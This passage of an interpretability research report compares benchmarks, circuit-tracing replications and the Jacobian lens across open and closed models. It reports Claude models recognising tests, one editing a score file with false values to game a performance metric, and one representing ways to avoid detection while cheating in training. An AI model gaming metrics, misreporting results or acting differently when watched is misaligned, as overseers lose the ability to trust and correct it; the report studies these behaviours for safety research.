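Llama's SAE scores higher than Gemma's in one version and lower in the other. Both gaps are larger than the random variation between runs, so the ranking depends on which concepts the datasets contain and how the classifiers learn. Neither column shows which model represents concepts more clearly, because the SAEs also differ in width, sparsity and training text.

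The benchmark does better on reproducibility. Chanin reran nine published scores for one Gemma Scope SAE and came within 0.012 of all of them except SCR with 500 latents removed. But SAEBench's RAVEL code requires Gemma's layers to return a tuple, so it crashes with version 5.6.2 of the transformers library, where they return the activation itself. The code also works only for Gemma 2 2B, because its cities and prompts are specific to that model.

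Jing Huang and colleagues published RAVEL as a separate benchmark in 2024, using Llama 2 7B. MIB later applied it to Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. RAVEL's main score in SAEBench averages how often a swap changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged. For Chanin's larger Gemma SAE, these two rates varied between seeds by almost 0.02, but their average varied by only 0.001. When one rate rose, the other must have fallen by about the same amount, so two runs can have the same score but different side effects.

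AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, ranks methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting one. It uses Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Chanin cites its finding that steering with SAEs worked less well than prompting or adding the average difference between two sets of activations. Like the other benchmarks, AxBench supports claims about which method works best on the models it tests. Because it tests only two sizes from one family, its results give little evidence about whether the ranking would hold for another developer's model.

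### Known answers in constructed models

Nobody has a list of the features or circuits that a commercial model uses, so most benchmarks score methods on how well they predict the effects of interventions. To check whether a method finds the true mechanism, researchers have to build a model whose mechanism they already know. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers made this way. It assigns each step of a written algorithm to a component, then trains the network so that swapping a component's activation has the same effect as swapping the result of its step.

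MIB includes one InterpBench model that performs a version of the IOI task. A method's score on this model is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5.

| Method | InterpBench (higher is better) | CMD for IOI on GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
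| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |

EAP with average activations was much worse than EAP-IG-inputs at finding faithful circuits in GPT-2, but better at finding the true connections in the constructed model. Faithfulness may be a poor guide to which connections a model uses, or the constructed model may be too different from GPT-2 for the comparison to show this. Results from a single constructed model aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

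Results on artificial data can also depend on how the data is constructed. Chanin's artificial activations come from 16,384 known features, some of which can fire only when a more general one does. When he changed how often the features fired or how much their strength varied, the correlation between SCR with ten latents removed and the true quality of the SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A measure that tracks SAE quality on one artificial dataset could therefore fail on a real model whose features follow different statistics.

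The benchmarks are also limited to relatively small models. The largest has about 9 billion parameters, while Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from 2024, has 45 times as many. The tasks are simple too, such as two-digit sums and four-choice questions, and don't involve the long reasoning and tool use of current frontier systems. Choosing harder tasks wouldn't be enough, because MIB requires a counterfactual prompt that changes one thing and a short answer to score. Such prompts and answers are hard to write for deception, since a model can deceive in many different words and the researcher may not know what an honest version of the model would have said.

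## Comparing findings from developers that keep their models closed

Outsiders can't run these benchmarks on the strongest commercial models because the developers keep the weights private. A customer can send Claude a prompt and read the answer, but can't record or change the model's activations. Public findings about the internals of closed models therefore come mostly from the developers, who use their own dictionaries and tools. Anthropic has published SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI has published some from GPT-4, but neither company has access to the internals of the other's model.

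### Recent findings about Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes an internal analysis of whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Hua points out in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that SAE latents related to evaluations fired more often as post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) went on. The latents also fired on emails staged to tempt the model into blackmail, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the latents by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

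In July 2026 the company reported a similar result from a different method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define without training a dictionary. They measure how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would move the final layer's stream at that position and later ones, and average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

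$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into logits. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

The list included "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the blackmail emails, before it had written anything. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the model never threatened blackmail in this scenario, but sometimes did after the researchers removed the directions for such words. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed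 the false values.

The SAE and J-lens results support each other, since a quirk of one dictionary is unlikely to explain both. But they come from the same company and model. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia add in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, which could change what it does next. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, still expects some real effect, because the model had refrained from blackmail even when it didn't mention being tested.

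A third method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that researchers used these descriptions to find that Claude Mythos Preview had represented ways to avoid detection while cheating on a training task. They also traced Opus 4.6's habit of sometimes answering English questions in other languages to particular training data.

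An outsider would need more than the published material to repeat any of this:

| Finding | What a repeat would need | What Anthropic released |
|---|---|---|
| Test-awareness latents in Sonnet 4.5 | Weights, checkpoints from post-training, the SAE, the chosen latents and steering strengths | Written results |
| J-lens readings of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Weights and the test prompts | The formula, code and a demonstration on open models |
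| Descriptions of activations in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | Weights and the two trained copies | Code and a demonstration on open models |

Even two Claude models can be hard for outsiders to compare. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. A reader can't tell whether Sonnet 5's representations distinguish the two better than Sonnet 4.5's do unless Anthropic measured both models in the same way.

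### Tracing circuits in open models

Outsiders can apply a developer's method to an open model and look for the same result. The largest effort of this kind began with two papers Anthropic published in March 2025 on circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Willison, 2025) highlights their finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

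The method draws an attribution graph, a map of which latents influenced which others on one prompt. It replaces each MLP block with transcoders, then holds the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at the values they took on that prompt. Everything between one latent and the next is then linear, so the input to latent $t$ is an exact sum:

$$a_t = b_t + \sum_s w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $b_t$ is a constant, and each $w_{s\to t}$ is the direct contribution of a token's embedding, an earlier latent or an error node, which contains whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *circuit-tracer* that graphs explain little when much of the influence comes from error nodes, and that graphs often miss the features that determine where attention heads attend.

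On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released the method as a free library called circuit-tracer. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the library's first use on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope, so Anthropic's method ran on another developer's model and dictionary. The library has since worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

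In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint report, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own version of circuit tracing, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes one of them. According to the joint report, the replications reproduced many of the original findings, although the graphs had missing pieces and some components that nobody could interpret. It also says that the behaviours in the small models used for the replications were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

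The clearest example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic had studied in Haiku. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tested the same two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, in an open model:

| Change to the latents | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "capital" | Texas |
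| Suppress "Texas" | Albany, the capital of New York |
| Add "California" | Sacramento |

The two-step account predicts these changes. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, suppressing "Texas" would have been unlikely to produce another state's capital. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof.

Another Haiku finding was that latents for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline to answer. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* used transcoders and found corresponding latents in Gemma 2 2B, spread over layers 4 to 10. It cites work by Ferrando and colleagues that used SAEs on the same model and found the latents concentrated at layer 9. Ferrando and colleagues tested only English, which may explain part of the difference, but the use of SAEs in one study and transcoders in the other may explain much of it. If the two results had come from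 different companies' models, a reader could easily have concluded that one model recognises names at a single depth and the other does so gradually.

Addition illustrates the risk even better, because two developers could publish different mechanisms for models that add in exactly the same way. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task show something more like a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to transcoders, which preserve information but can break up geometric structure. Each graph also covers only one sum, such as 57 + 39, rather than addition in general.

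The replications had no agreed score for how closely a graph from Gemma matched one from Claude. Researchers judged agreement by whether the steps looked the same and whether interventions had the predicted effects. They also computed a replacement score, the share of influence that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. This score measures how complete a graph is and varies with the type of transcoder, so it can't be used to measure agreement between models.

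### The J-lens on Qwen

The J-lens results are easier to test because the method doesn't depend on the seed of a trained dictionary. Its directions also come with labels, so the direction for "fraud" in one model corresponds by definition to the direction for "fraud" in another. This avoids the problem of matching SAE features across models. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models.

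Nanda and colleagues repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to compute the lens.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Replace the item the model has silently chosen, and see whether its report changes | Weak but positive effect |
| Ask the model to hold a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Compare layers with CKA to see whether they fall into bands | Similar bands, but less clean |
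| Find and swap concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Find associated concepts | Low scores, but judged a success |
| Swap the middle step of a two-step fact | Worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Find the planned word in poetry and the middle steps of arithmetic | Failed |

For the tests of reading, they recorded where the expected word ranked in the lens's list and took the harmonic mean of its ranks, which gives most weight to the best ones. For example, ranks of 1 and 100 have a harmonic mean of about 2, compared with an ordinary mean of 50.5. For the tests of swapping, they measured how much the probability of the new correct answer changed.

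Some of the verdicts needed judgement. The association scores were low, but the dataset accepted only one answer per question, and the researchers found relevant words ranked high when they read the examples. These are reasonable grounds for discounting the low scores, but meeting a success criterion chosen after seeing the scores is weaker evidence than meeting one fixed in advance.

The two-step facts are harder to classify. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the middle step (such as France) changed the answer more than swapping the answer (Paris), which suggests that the model computes the answer from the middle step. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other. Alternatively, Qwen may skip the middle step on such facts, and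 this test can't distinguish the two explanations.

Vocabulary can also create a false difference between models. The lens finds only concepts that have their own token. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean", and Nanda and colleagues found that these appear on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues. When they steered against these tokens, Qwen was more likely to miss a pun. They suspect that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same concept, but the lens would find it only in Qwen.

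### Interpreting successes and failures

Finding the same mechanism in open models such as Gemma and Qwen is evidence that it is fairly common, which makes the original claim about Claude somewhat more plausible. But it doesn't check the original experiment. The Dallas test in an open model would have come out the same even if Anthropic had mislabelled a latent or made a mistake in its steering code.

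Failed replications have more possible explanations than successful ones. The open model may lack the mechanism or be too weak for the task, or the researchers may have used an unsuitable dictionary, lens or steering strength. Nanda and colleagues think experimenter error and weaker abilities are both plausible explanations for the failures on poetry and arithmetic in Qwen. Neuronpedia also failed to reproduce poetry planning in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using natural-language descriptions, and found that it is easy to steer small models too strongly.

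A model may have a mechanism even if a method fails to find it. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a mechanism, and a method detects it in 60% of those, with no false alarms. The method will find nothing in 70 models, and 20 of those will have the mechanism, so the chance that a model has it after a failure is still 29%. A second dictionary or a probe on the raw activations would reduce this chance more than another run of the same method, provided the two methods tend to miss different things.

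### One protocol inside several companies

Developers could make their findings more comparable without releasing any weights if they agreed on prompts, code and analysis choices, ran the same experiment on their own models and published the numbers. NDIF already works in a similar way for open models, since researchers send their experiments to the hosted model. Evidence from open models indicates which numbers would be worth publishing.

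| Output | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a behaviour that patching restores | Yes, on fixed prompts that both models can do | The ratio removes differences in the scale of the logits |
| Change in how often the model misbehaves | Yes, with random directions as a control | It measures behaviour, not activations |
| Calibrated similarity scores | Yes, with the same inputs and preprocessing | Shuffled inputs supply the chance level |
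| Circuit benchmark scores | Partly, if each developer runs several methods | Exact edge patching failed on Qwen where another method succeeded |
| SAE benchmark scores | No | They also reflect each dictionary's width, sparsity and training text |
| Latent numbers | No | Their order is arbitrary, even for two SAEs on one model |
| Feature counts | No | Wider dictionaries split concepts into more latents |
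| Raw steering strengths | No | Typical activation lengths differ between models |

Developers who report patching results should include the unmodified model's scores, so that readers can spot a small denominator. They should also report both accuracy and logit differences, because the two measures gave conflicting results in Xu's tests of OLMoE.

Similarity scores need data from both models, but not the activations themselves. For mutual nearest neighbours, each developer could run the same 1,000 sentences and send a third party the indices of each sentence's ten nearest neighbours, a total of 10,000 indices per layer. The third party could then compute the overlap and do the shuffling. CKA would reveal much more, because anyone who has the full table $XX^\top$ can reconstruct the sentence vectors except for an unknown rotation. A shared dictionary like Jiralerspong and Bricken's would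 be harder still, because one company would have to hand over millions of activations for training.

To compare test awareness, each developer could train a probe on the same set of staged and real conversations, suppress the direction it finds, and report how often its model misbehaves before and after. The developers would have to scale the steering strength to each model's activations and report results at several strengths, because the same relative strength can affect two models differently. A rise from 0% to 5% in one model and from 0% to 20% in another would then be a meaningful difference in behaviour, if suppressing random directions had no such effect. But the developers still would not know whether the second model relied more on recognising tests or the probe had found a better direction in it.

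Outsiders would also have to trust the developers' numbers. A developer could score only some of the prompts by mistake, as the AI agent in the acronym study did. As a partial safeguard, every developer could also run the same code on an open model, where anyone could check the result. This would catch errors in the shared setup, but not errors that affect only the closed model.

In the work described here, no two developers ran an agreed protocol on their closed models. The 2025 collaboration came closest because of who its members were, but its replications used open models. Barez and colleagues have since proposed a standard way to evaluate interpretability claims, which could be a starting point for a protocol. Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the J-lens. Nanda and colleagues computed one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, using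 four prompts. Nanda considers the method worth trying on Gemini.
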